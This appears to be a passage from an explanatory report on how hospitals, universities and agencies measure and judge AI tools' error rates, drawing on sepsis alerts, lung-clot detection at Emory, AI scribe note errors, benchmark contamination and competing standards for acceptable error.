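# Governing AI Error Rates in Hospitals, Universities and Government Agencies

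## What is an AI error rate, and what does it leave out?

An AI error rate is the share of cases in a given set for which an AI tool's output is wrong, judged against some source of right answers. Hospitals, universities and government agencies use these rates to decide whether to buy a tool and how far to rely on it. Their tools read brain scans, write up medical appointments, match faces to police photographs and estimate whether a machine wrote a student's essay. All of these tools make mistakes that a single percentage describes poorly.

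The Epic Sepsis Model is one such tool in daily use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, built the model to give every adult in a hospital's emergency department and wards a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every fifteen minutes from laboratory results, vital signs, medication and other entries in the record. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a level the hospital has set. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 US hospitals were using the current version as of August 2025, by Epic's own count.

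### Four possible outcomes

An alert can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured all four outcomes at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They ran the model on 198,494 hospital encounters (an encounter is one visit or stay) without showing the scores to clinicians, then checked which patients had developed sepsis. With the alert set at a score of 9, their published percentages work out to roughly these counts:

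| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,806 (true positives) | 37,184 (false positives) | 41,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,026 (false negatives) | 155,478 (true negatives) | 156,504 |
| Total | 5,832 | 192,662 | 198,494 |

Each of the usual measures is one cell of this table divided by a row or column total:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the tool flags: 4,806 out of 5,832, or 82.4%.
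- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool leaves unflagged: 155,478 out of 192,662, or 80.7%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the tool wrongly flags. It equals one minus specificity, here 19.3%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real: 4,806 out of 41,990, or 11.4%.

A nurse who receives an alert knows that the tool flagged the patient but not yet whether the patient has sepsis, so the 11.4% is more relevant to her next step than the 82.4%.

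Accuracy, the share of all cases that the tool gets right, is about 81% here. Software that never raised an alert would be 97% accurate, because 97% of these encounters involved no sepsis. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that the rarer a condition is, the easier it is to beat a real model on accuracy by declaring everyone healthy. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for public-sector buyers, nonetheless lists 85% to 100% as a generally good range for accuracy, which would include the software that never raises an alert but exclude this tool. The guide adds that the range varies by use.

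### Why rare conditions produce so many false alarms

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of real cases among all the cases a tool sees. Suppose a tool sees N cases and a share π of them are real. With sensitivity Se, it correctly flags Se·π·N cases. With specificity Sp, it wrongly flags (1 − Sp)(1 − π)·N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and leaves:

PPV = Se·π / (Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π))

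Take 10,000 cases and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity:

| Prevalence | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |

Both rows describe the same tool. When it is used where the condition is rarer, most of its flags become false alarms, even though its accuracy rises slightly.

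A hospital alert can be right less often at one site than at another because the condition is rarer there. When Wong and colleagues set the sepsis alert to catch 60% of cases at each site, specificity was 96% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 94% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Yet only 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were right, compared with 25% of Emory's, because sepsis was about half as common among MetroHealth's patients. PPV, the share of alerts that are right, also varies for AI that looks for bleeding in the brain. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a PPV of roughly 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients and a higher PPV in groups where bleeds are common, such as trauma patients.

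Doctors find this hard too. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that stated a test's sensitivity, its specificity and the prevalence of the disease. On a coronavirus problem, 28 of the 30 physicians got the PPV wrong. Across all eight problems, physicians did not significantly outscore students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. The best-known mistakes are confusing sensitivity with PPV and ignoring prevalence. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people reason better with counts of cases than with percentages, so institutions have a good reason to ask vendors for the full table.

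### Thresholds and calibration

Tools like the sepsis model produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases missed cases. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have missed about 1,000 sepsis encounters and raised about 37,000 false alarms. A higher threshold that caught only 60% of cases had a PPV of 20%, which works out to some 2,300 missed encounters and 14,000 false alarms. No threshold brought the PPV above 50%.

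The better trade-off depends on how much harm each error does. In the GovAI Coalition's example of software that counts hikers in the woods for safety purposes, mistaking a deer for a person matters much less than missing a person. Gunshot detection has to keep both errors low, because missing a shooting and sending police to fireworks both harm the city. Statistics alone cannot determine which error matters more. Dutta and colleagues chose a threshold of 9 using a standard formula that gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but Van Calster and colleagues object that the two are almost never equally important in medicine. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that in practice each organization picks its own threshold.

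A score is also not necessarily a probability. A tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the cases to which it assigns a 10% risk turn out to be real. The sepsis model's raw scores are not calibrated this way, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

AUROC, one of the most common summary figures, cannot detect a calibration problem. It is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the model would then steer women at extremely high risk away from the surgery they need. A tool can also rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.89, but almost nine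 in ten of its flags were wrong.

### What counts as a case, and who counts as sick

Two evaluations of the same tool can disagree because they count different things. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's PPV was 14.5% when each hospital stay was counted once, but about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one, when each prediction was counted separately. A manager planning a watchlist of patients needs the per-stay figure, while the per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when every alert goes to their phone.

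The reference standard, or source of right answers, matters as much. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 sepsis encounters under Sepsis-3, the definition researchers mostly use, and 2,366 under a definition based on US hospital quality reporting. The PPV they reported was 11.4% under the first definition and 6.8% under the second.

Another weakness of Sepsis-3 is that it counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so it misses untreated sepsis. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both may also produce the evidence used to count that alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results.

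Excluding patients can change the measured error rate even more. On Epic's recommendation, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 30% of sepsis encounters at the University of Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

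### Errors in generated text

The two-by-two table does not work for tools that write prose. AI scribes, for example, draft clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. Nobody can count the facts that a note correctly left out, so specificity cannot be calculated, and evaluators count types of error instead. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded and scripted consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and classified the errors in the resulting 565 notes.

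Some errors are fabrications, often called hallucinations, which have no basis in the input. In one recording the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, but the note lists an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin in a suspected heart attack. Others are wrong facts, as when Cetraben, a skin cream, was recorded as cetirizine, an antihistamine. Omissions are the hardest to catch, because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. One doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the doctor's advice and not the diagnosis.

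Some of these errors are much more serious than others, so a count needs to weight them by severity. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians graded 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm). They gave a 2 to an electrocardiogram recorded as an echocardiogram and a 4 to a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%.

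A vendor could truthfully advertise two very different success rates for those same notes, since 94.7% were free of errors rated 4 or 5 but only 68% were free of any concern. "95% accurate" could also refer to sentences rather than notes. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, only 36% of notes will be entirely correct. Published hallucination rates for AI medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest figure matches the rate from a vendor-affiliated study that, according to Fox and colleagues, counted sentences.

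An AI error rate may depend more on the strictness of the reviewer than on anything else. Fox and colleagues had one AI model propose possible errors, then told that model and a second one from another developer to reject any they could reasonably dispute. A third model settled disagreements. By that standard, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error. When they re-reviewed a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 confirmed errors, but in the same sittings they also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine. This could mean either that the strict count is too low or that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them, and the study does not establish which.

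A single error percentage for generated text also leaves out variation between runs and any comparison with humans. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that AI systems can behave differently on the same input, so one error-free note does not guarantee another. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

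### Who is involved, and what they owe

The vendor supplies the tool and usually publishes its accuracy figures. The deployer is the institution that uses the tool and acts on its output. Regulators set rules for selling or using it. The affected person is the patient, student, suspect or benefits claimant, who rarely chose the tool and may not know it exists.

Responsibility for an error rate is hard to divide between vendor and deployer because both can affect it. Epic designed the sepsis model and specified its inputs, but Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, and each hospital sets the threshold.

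Hospitals, universities and agencies also differ from most software buyers because their errors can harm people to whom they owe duties. When a shop's recommendation engine makes a bad suggestion, the shop itself bears the loss of a sale. A hospital, however, owes each patient a duty of care. A university that uses an AI writing detector to accuse a student owes that student a fair process, and an agency needs a lawful basis for denying a benefit. An institution can have a low average error rate and still fail in its duty to one of these people.

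### Conditions of acceptable performance

An institution can use an error rate once it has written down the circumstances in which the rate holds. These written circumstances, called conditions of acceptable performance, are the task, population, inputs, model version, threshold, reviewer and highest tolerated error rates under which a deployer has evidence that a tool's errors are tolerable. In the example below for the sepsis model, the population, inputs, version and threshold follow Dutta and colleagues, while the task, reviewer and limits are invented for illustration.

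| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Prompt a bedside check for sepsis; the alert does not trigger treatment |
| Population | Adults in the system's nine hospitals, excluding direct psychiatric admissions, endoscopy patients, transfers to labor and delivery, and stays under an hour |
| Inputs | Age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures from the hospital's own records |
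| Model version | Version 2, trained on local encounters from January to May 2023 |
| Threshold | A score of 9 |
| Reviewer | The patient's nurse, who calls a physician if sepsis looks likely |
| Highest tolerated error rates | 20% of sepsis encounters missed and 20% of other encounters flagged, counted per encounter against Sepsis-3 |

The measured rates, 17.6% missed and 19.3% wrongly flagged, fall just inside both limits, but they apply only to this mix of patients. The model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, so a hospital that wanted to use the alert only in intensive care would have to gather new evidence and fill in the table again.

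## Do a vendor's accuracy figures hold inside an institution?

A vendor's accuracy figures often do not hold inside an institution. They describe one version of a tool, set to one threshold and run on cases the vendor collected, and an institution usually changes several of these when it starts using the tool. The clearest examples come from radiology, because US regulators publish vendors' test results and hospitals have radiologists' reports to check them against. At Emory, a university health system in Atlanta, one tool found about 87% of lung clots, compared with about 95% in its vendor's test. It also raised far fewer false alarms than the vendor's figures implied, so it is unclear whether the tool did worse at Emory or ran at a different setting.

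### What lies behind a vendor figure

The lung-clot tool is part of BriefCase, a product of the Israeli company Aidoc. A clot that lodges in the arteries of the lungs, called a pulmonary embolism, can kill suddenly. Radiologists look for one on a CT scan taken after an injection of dye. BriefCase analyzes each scan as it arrives and notifies the radiologist if it flags a possible clot. Radiologists still read every scan, but the alerts are meant to help them read urgent ones sooner.

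Aidoc reported a sensitivity of 94.86% and a specificity of 94.04% to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The summary it filed, reproduced in Innolitics' *BriefCase* (2022), contains much of what a buyer needs to interpret these figures. Aidoc ran the tool on 499 past scans from six US sites. It excluded scans with technical faults, such as movement or badly timed dye, and accepted only scans from 64-slice machines or better, with slices no more than 3 mm thick. Three senior radiologists decided which scans showed a clot. The reported figures are for the tool's default threshold, and the summary also lists results for two others.

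Of the 499 scans, 214 (43%) showed a clot, compared with 10.7% at Emory. Adding positive cases to a test set is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, since only about 53 of 499 typical Emory scans would have shown a clot. But the result depends on which cases are chosen, and large, obvious clots will produce a better figure than small ones. Aidoc's summary does not give the clots' location or age, as Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) point out in the Emory study, *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*.

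The summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 91.0% to 97.4% for sensitivity. The interval covers only chance variation in which clots ended up in the sample. Sensitivity could fall outside it at a hospital with different patients, older scanners or a different threshold, so a buyer should not treat it as the range to expect locally.

### How much testing US clearance requires

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the vendor to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) describes two other routes: De Novo classification, for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, and premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness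 for high-risk devices. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorizations by June 2026, counting successive versions separately, and 96.2% came through 510(k).

A cleared tool can serve as the predicate, or comparison device, for a later one. Aidoc's 2022 lung-clot tool had an earlier version of BriefCase as its predicate, and was itself the predicate for a 2024 version. In both tests, Aidoc's goal was 80% for sensitivity and specificity. BriefCase comfortably exceeded that goal, but a tool with exactly 80% sensitivity would have missed about 656 of the 3,279 scans with clots at Emory.

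There is little public evidence of testing for most devices. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviews the FDA summaries for 717 radiology devices. Of these, 208 (29%) had some clinical testing, and only 33 (5%) had prospective testing, which means testing on new cases as they arrive. Vendors had tested 56 (8%) with a human operator, although people use most of these devices alongside their own judgment. Six devices had all three kinds of testing.

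Many summaries also omit basic facts about the tests that were done. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined summaries for 691 devices and found a sample size for 46.7% of them, with a median of 300. Only 18.4% reported where the testing took place, and 4.5% reported the demographics of the people tested. Aidoc's summary is unusually informative by comparison.

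Few vendors have published evidence on whether their devices help patients, which is a separate question from accuracy. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials had a main outcome such as death or serious illness. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that such evidence is rare.

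The FDA does not treat earlier clearances as proof that the next product will work. In April 2026 it refused a request to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software like BriefCase, from 510(k) review. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

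### The Emory study

Mansuri and colleagues checked two Aidoc tools across Emory's 17 facilities, using scans from April 2023 to April 2025. One was the lung-clot tool, and the other looks for incidental clots, which appear on CT scans ordered for another reason, when the radiologist may be concentrating on a tumor or an injury. Both ran automatically on every eligible scan. Aidoc supplied the tools' outputs but had no role in the study's design or analysis.

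| | Aidoc's test | Emory |
|---|---|---|
| **Lung-clot tool** | | |
| Scans (with a clot) | 499 (214) | 30,678 (3,279) |
| Sensitivity | 94.86% | 86.8% |
| Specificity | 94.04% | 99.1% |
| **Incidental-clot tool** | | |
| Scans (with a clot) | 159 (78) | 37,191 (457) |
| Sensitivity | 89.7% | 73.5% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 99.8% |

The Emory paper gives two cleared specificities for the lung-clot tool, 94.04% and 90.1%. The clearance summary for that tool lists 94.04%, but the 90.1% comes from the FDA summary for a separate tool, the one for incidental clots.

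The lung-clot tool failed to flag about 433 of Emory's 3,279 scans with clots. It would have missed about 169 at the vendor's sensitivity. Radiologists reported a clot on all 433 unflagged scans, which is how the study could count them, but those patients may have lost the faster reading that a flag is meant to prompt. The incidental-clot tool failed to flag 121 of 457 scans with clots, compared with about 47 at the vendor's rate. Both drops in sensitivity are too large to be explained by chance in Aidoc's smaller samples.

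Specificity, by contrast, was higher at Emory than the vendor reported. Emory's figures imply about 236 false alarms from the lung-clot tool in two years, compared with about 1,633 at the vendor's specificity. A radiology department will probably take flags more seriously if false alarms come about every three days rather than twice a day.

The tool missed a larger share of clots in smaller arteries. It flagged 99.3% of saddle clots, which straddle the point where the main lung artery divides, and 91.2% of clots in the next large branches. It flagged 82.3% in the segmental arteries further out and 72.9% in the subsegmental arteries, the smallest group. A clot's age mattered almost as much as its location. The tool flagged 89.7% of acute clots but only 65.3% of older ones, which made up 12% of the clots and almost a third of the misses.

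Sensitivity differed less between groups of patients. It was 87.1% for women and 86.4% for men, and 85.9% for Black patients and 88.5% for white patients. The lowest figure in the breakdown by age and setting was 77.1%, for outpatients aged 40 to 65, but it is based on only 83 clots.

The headline figures leave out nearly a quarter of the 40,490 lung-clot scans. Mansuri and colleagues excluded 8,127 that the radiologist had described as inadequate and 1,685 with an uncertain result. These scans had no reliable right answer, and Aidoc had also excluded inadequate scans from its own test. But the tool ran on them in daily use, and radiologists saw the flags. The study did not measure how often those flags were right.

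### Case mix and prevalence

A tool's overall sensitivity is an average of its sensitivities for different kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. At Emory, 88% of clots were acute and 12% were older:

0.88 × 89.7% + 0.12 × 65.3% ≈ 86.8%

If 30% of another hospital's clots were older ones, the same software would have a sensitivity of about 82% there. The published figure would be off by 12 or 13 percentage points, even though neither the vendor nor the hospital had done anything wrong.

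Case mix probably does not explain the whole gap at Emory. Even if every clot there had been acute, sensitivity would have been 89.7%, still below Aidoc's 94.86%. Clot size could explain the gap only if Aidoc's test set was very unusual. At the rates Emory measured, sensitivity would reach 94.86% only if roughly 45% of the clots in a test set were saddle clots and the other 55% were in the next large branches. At Emory, saddle clots were 4.5% of the total.

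Prevalence affects the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right, rather than the sensitivity. In Aidoc's test set, where 43% of scans had a clot, about 92% of the lung-clot tool's flags were right. The clearance summary reports a lower PPV of 73.7%, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 15%. At Emory's prevalence of 10.7%, the vendor's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 66%. Emory measured a PPV of 92.3%, because the tool raised so few false alarms there.

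The incidental-clot tool shows how large this effect can be. The FDA summary for a newer version, cleared in February 2025, lists a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 91.4%, but a PPV of only 22.2%. Incidental clots are so rare that nearly four out of five flags would be false. A buyer who looked only at sensitivity and specificity could expect nine out of ten flags to be right.

### Scanners and other inputs

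Software trained on one kind of image can fail on another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) altered 21 public CT scans to imitate different scanner settings. The scans contained 126 lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. A publicly available research model found 57 of them (45.2%) in the original scans. Adding noise, as a lower radiation dose would, barely changed the result. With simulated 5 mm slices, the model found 33 (26.2%), because a thick slice blends a small nodule with the healthy tissue above and below it.

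This was a small pilot with a research model and simulated changes, so its percentages can't be applied to BriefCase. The mechanism still applies to commercial tools. Aidoc's lung-clot test accepted slices of up to 3 mm, so a hospital that sends the software 5 mm slices would be using it outside the conditions in which the 94.86% was measured. Averages can also obscure failures on individual scans. One scan in Soliman's set had ten nodules, and the model found none of them at any setting, including the original.

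The type of scan can also differ. Aidoc's 2022 summary for its incidental-clot tool covers chest CT scans, and the test scans were taken on Philips and Toshiba machines. Emory's comparison included abdominal scans, which show the lung arteries less completely, according to the study. Any drop in sensitivity on those scans would come from using the tool on images that the vendor's figure did not cover.

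Tools that work from records have a similar problem. The sepsis model's scores are unreliable until a blood count arrives, so two hospitals that buy the same model could get different error rates if one hospital's laboratory works faster.

### What counted as the right answer

In Aidoc's test, three radiologists examined the images to decide which scans had clots. Emory could not do that for 30,678 scans, so it used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to sort radiologists' reports on those scans into positive, negative and uncertain. GPT-4o's labels matched doctors' labels on 97% of 200 reports set aside as a check.

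Two kinds of error in these labels make the tool look better than it is, as Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge. Radiologists had already seen the tool's flag when they wrote their reports, so they were more likely to notice a faint clot if the tool had flagged it. A clot that both the radiologist and the tool missed would count as a correct negative.

GPT-4o's labeling errors could make the tool look worse than it is. In the check, GPT-4o wrongly found a clot in 8% of the clot-free reports, excluding uncertain cases. The rate across the whole study must have been far lower, because at 8% most of the "clots" would have been labeling errors and the tool could not have matched 87% of them. But with more than 27,000 clot-free scans, even a 1% error rate would create about 270 false clots. The tool would correctly leave most of them unflagged, and the study would count them as misses. That is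 about the size of the gap between 433 and 169. The differences between kinds of clot also appeared in 500 cases that people labeled by hand, which suggests that at least those differences are real.

The shortfall in the incidental-clot tool has better support. A dedicated scan within 30 days confirmed a clot in 61 patients whose first report had mentioned a definite or possible incidental one. The tool had flagged 42 of the 61 first scans, or 69%, close to the 73.5% found using the reports alone. These patients may not be typical, because their doctors had a reason to order a second scan.

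Sometimes the definitions differ, as they did in the two counts of sepsis cases at Mass General Brigham. A vendor and a hospital that use different definitions can publish different error rates even if the tool hasn't changed.

### Threshold and software version

Aidoc's summary has a possible explanation for the Emory result that needs no fault in the tool. The lung-clot software has a default threshold and two alternatives, one that catches more clots and one that raises fewer false alarms. The table applies Aidoc's figures for each to Emory's 3,279 scans with clots and 27,399 without:

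| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Clots not flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches more clots | 98.60% | 85.26% | 46 | 4,039 |
| Default | 94.86% | 94.04% | 169 | 1,633 |
| Fewer false alarms | 86.45% | 98.25% | 444 | 479 |
| Measured at Emory | 86.8% | 99.1% | 433 | 236 |

Emory's results are close to the third row and slightly better on both measures. If Emory ran the lung-clot software at that setting, the software performed about as well as Aidoc said it would, and the apparent shortfall comes from comparing it with the wrong row. This is a plausible inference, because a less suitable population or poorer images would normally reduce sensitivity without raising specificity so much. But the study does not report which setting Emory used, and excluding the uncertain scans would also raise specificity, so Emory could have used the default setting. Aidoc should be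 able to tell customers which threshold their software uses.

Mansuri and colleagues also could not confirm that Emory used the version of the lung-clot tool that the FDA cleared in 2022. In July 2024, partway through the Emory study, the FDA cleared a version that Aidoc had retrained on more data. Its default sensitivity and specificity were both 94.39%, on the same 499 scans as before. If Emory updated the software when the new version came out, its 86.8% would be an average across the two versions.

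Epic's sepsis model is the best-known case of accuracy figures still being cited after the software they describe was replaced. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested the first version at the University of Michigan. Epic's documents gave an AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues were still citing those two percentages in August 2026.

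Epic built that version as a single model for every customer, and has since replaced it with the one Mass General Brigham tested, which a hospital can train on its own past patients. The AUROC was 0.63 in the 2021 study and 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, but the difference does not measure the improvement exactly, because the hospitals and the ways of counting sepsis differed. The 2021 result is not evidence about the model hospitals now buy, but it is still good evidence that a vendor's figures can be badly wrong for a particular hospital.

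### The people who use the tool

A vendor can measure a tool accurately and still learn little about what happens when people use it. A randomized trial of medical chatbots led by researchers at the University of Oxford illustrates this. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and how urgently the patient should seek care. Some participants used one of three chatbots, while the control group could use any source they would normally turn to, such as a search engine.

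The researchers first gave the ten scenarios to the models directly. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either question.

Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and when a chatbot did suggest the right condition, participants did not always include it in their answer. Standard medical exam questions did not predict these problems, and neither did simulated patients, where another AI model plays the user. The failure of simulations matters because vendors can run them far more cheaply than a trial.

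The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024 and since replaced by much stronger ones. The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person with real chest pain may describe it differently. Greater medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, since the models could already identify the right condition about 95% of the time. A newer chatbot might do better by asking more questions or giving clearer advice. Before putting a chatbot on its website, a hospital needs to see results from members of the public using it, because a high exam score would not have revealed the failures found here.

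Staff, like patients, can affect a tool's results. A radiologist can ignore a correct flag, and a clerk can type a question in a way that the vendor never tested. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets and keep changing as people gain experience with a tool.

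### Benchmarks and contamination

Vendors of chatbots and other general-purpose AI often quote scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Medical benchmarks include questions from licensing exams. These tests cost little to run and help rule out models that lack basic knowledge, but the scores may overstate even that knowledge.

One reason is contamination, which happens when test questions end up in the data used to train a model. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where people post exam questions and discuss the answers. A model trained on those pages can then answer from memory. Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked, the model gets a share m of those right, and its accuracy on new questions is a. Its score will be:

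Score = c·m + (1 − c)·a

A model that is 70% accurate on new questions will score 79% on a test if 30% of the test questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. The buyer sees only the 79%. The vendor may not know the true figure either, because a simple search of the training data can miss questions that have been paraphrased or translated.

Keeping the test cases private reduces this risk. According to Aidoc's 2024 summary, the company kept its 499 scans away from the people developing the software. A milder form of the problem arises when a company tests many versions on the same scans and releases the best scorer, because it will tend to pick a version that suits those particular scans. Nothing in the summary suggests that Aidoc did this, but testing on a fresh set of cases would rule out the problem.

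Even a clean benchmark can be a poor guide to a local task. An exam question contains all the relevant facts and has one right answer, whereas a discharge summary has to draw on a long and sometimes contradictory record. A mistake in the summary may be an omission, which no multiple-choice test would detect. Similarly, a benefits agency's chatbot has to apply that agency's current rules, and even a perfect score on general legal questions would not show whether it can.

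Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are a necessary starting point but "insufficient for validating real-world performance". Google sells health AI and has an interest in how people evaluate it, but this conclusion makes Google's own benchmark scores less useful as advertising. The paper recommends combining benchmarks with automated grading of free-text answers and expert review, and choosing test cases from the tasks that users will carry out.

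### Tools that match or beat their figures

Some tools do as well in use as in the vendor's test, or better. Mansuri and colleagues cite studies of the same lung-clot tool with sensitivities from 63.0% to 96.8%, and the top of that range is above Aidoc's own figure. For the incidental-clot tool, results from recent outside evaluations range from 50.0% to 96.4%. A hospital that knew only the vendor's figure could find that the tool performs better than expected or much worse.

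The average loss may be modest. A meta-analysis by Farzaei and colleagues (2025), cited in the Emory paper, found that FDA-approved algorithms for lung clots had a pooled sensitivity of 91% on their developers' data and 89% on outside data. Specificity fell further, from 94% to 88%, the opposite of what happened at Emory. A broader review of radiology algorithms by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), cited by Soliman, found that 70 of 86 did worse on outside data, about a quarter of them substantially.

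These reviews suggest that a buyer should expect some loss of accuracy but not assume that a tool will fail. A buyer cannot use them to predict the result at a particular site, because differences in patients and settings may add up or cancel out. BriefCase's results vary between hospitals by much more than the average drop, so a hospital would learn more from its own results than from any correction to the vendor's figure.

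A tool can also be useful even if it falls short of its published sensitivity. Mansuri and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' sensitivity for incidental clots rose from 80.0% to 96.2% with AI assistance. The benefit depends on whether the tool finds the clots that radiologists miss. At Emory, the lung-clot tool was weakest on the small, peripheral clots that radiologists also find hardest to see, so it may help less than its 86.8% sensitivity suggests.

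## What error rate is acceptable, and who decides?

The acceptable error rate for a tool depends on what the tool replaces, what each kind of error leads to and who suffers from it. An institution that has measured how often a tool is wrong on its own cases still has to decide whether that rate is good enough. In the UK, one chief constable makes that decision for every police force that searches the national database of custody photographs, and the government issues no guidance on it.

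### Four standards for one knee X-ray tool

The radiology department at Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen began using an AI tool to check knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, and sort patients before a clinician had looked at the images. On the first day, the tool got the first patient wrong. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023), members of the team describe how skeptical they became, even though the task was low-risk and a specialist later read every image.

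The tool had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test on outside data. In a research setting, human readers judging whether knee osteoarthritis was present differed from experts in 10% to 14% of cases. Whether 13% is acceptable depends on which of four standards the hospital applies.

The tool passes if it only has to be no worse than current human practice. Lenskjold and colleagues lean toward this standard. They see no general need for AI to make fewer errors than people, provided it performs reasonably well and helps departments that are short of staff. They also ask whether slightly more errors might be acceptable in exchange for a lighter workload. But the result depends on which human error rate the tool is compared with. It would fail against the 3% to 6% that earlier studies found for X-rays in general. Even at the same error rate as humans, a tool may miss cases that any radiologist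 would catch.

A hospital could instead require the tool to be better than human readers. The 13% figure does not show that it is. One argument for this stricter standard is that a software flaw can affect every patient at every hospital that uses the tool, while a radiologist's bad habits affect only that radiologist's patients. The drawback is that a hospital might reject a tool that is as accurate as its staff and much faster, leaving patients to wait longer for readings that are no more accurate.

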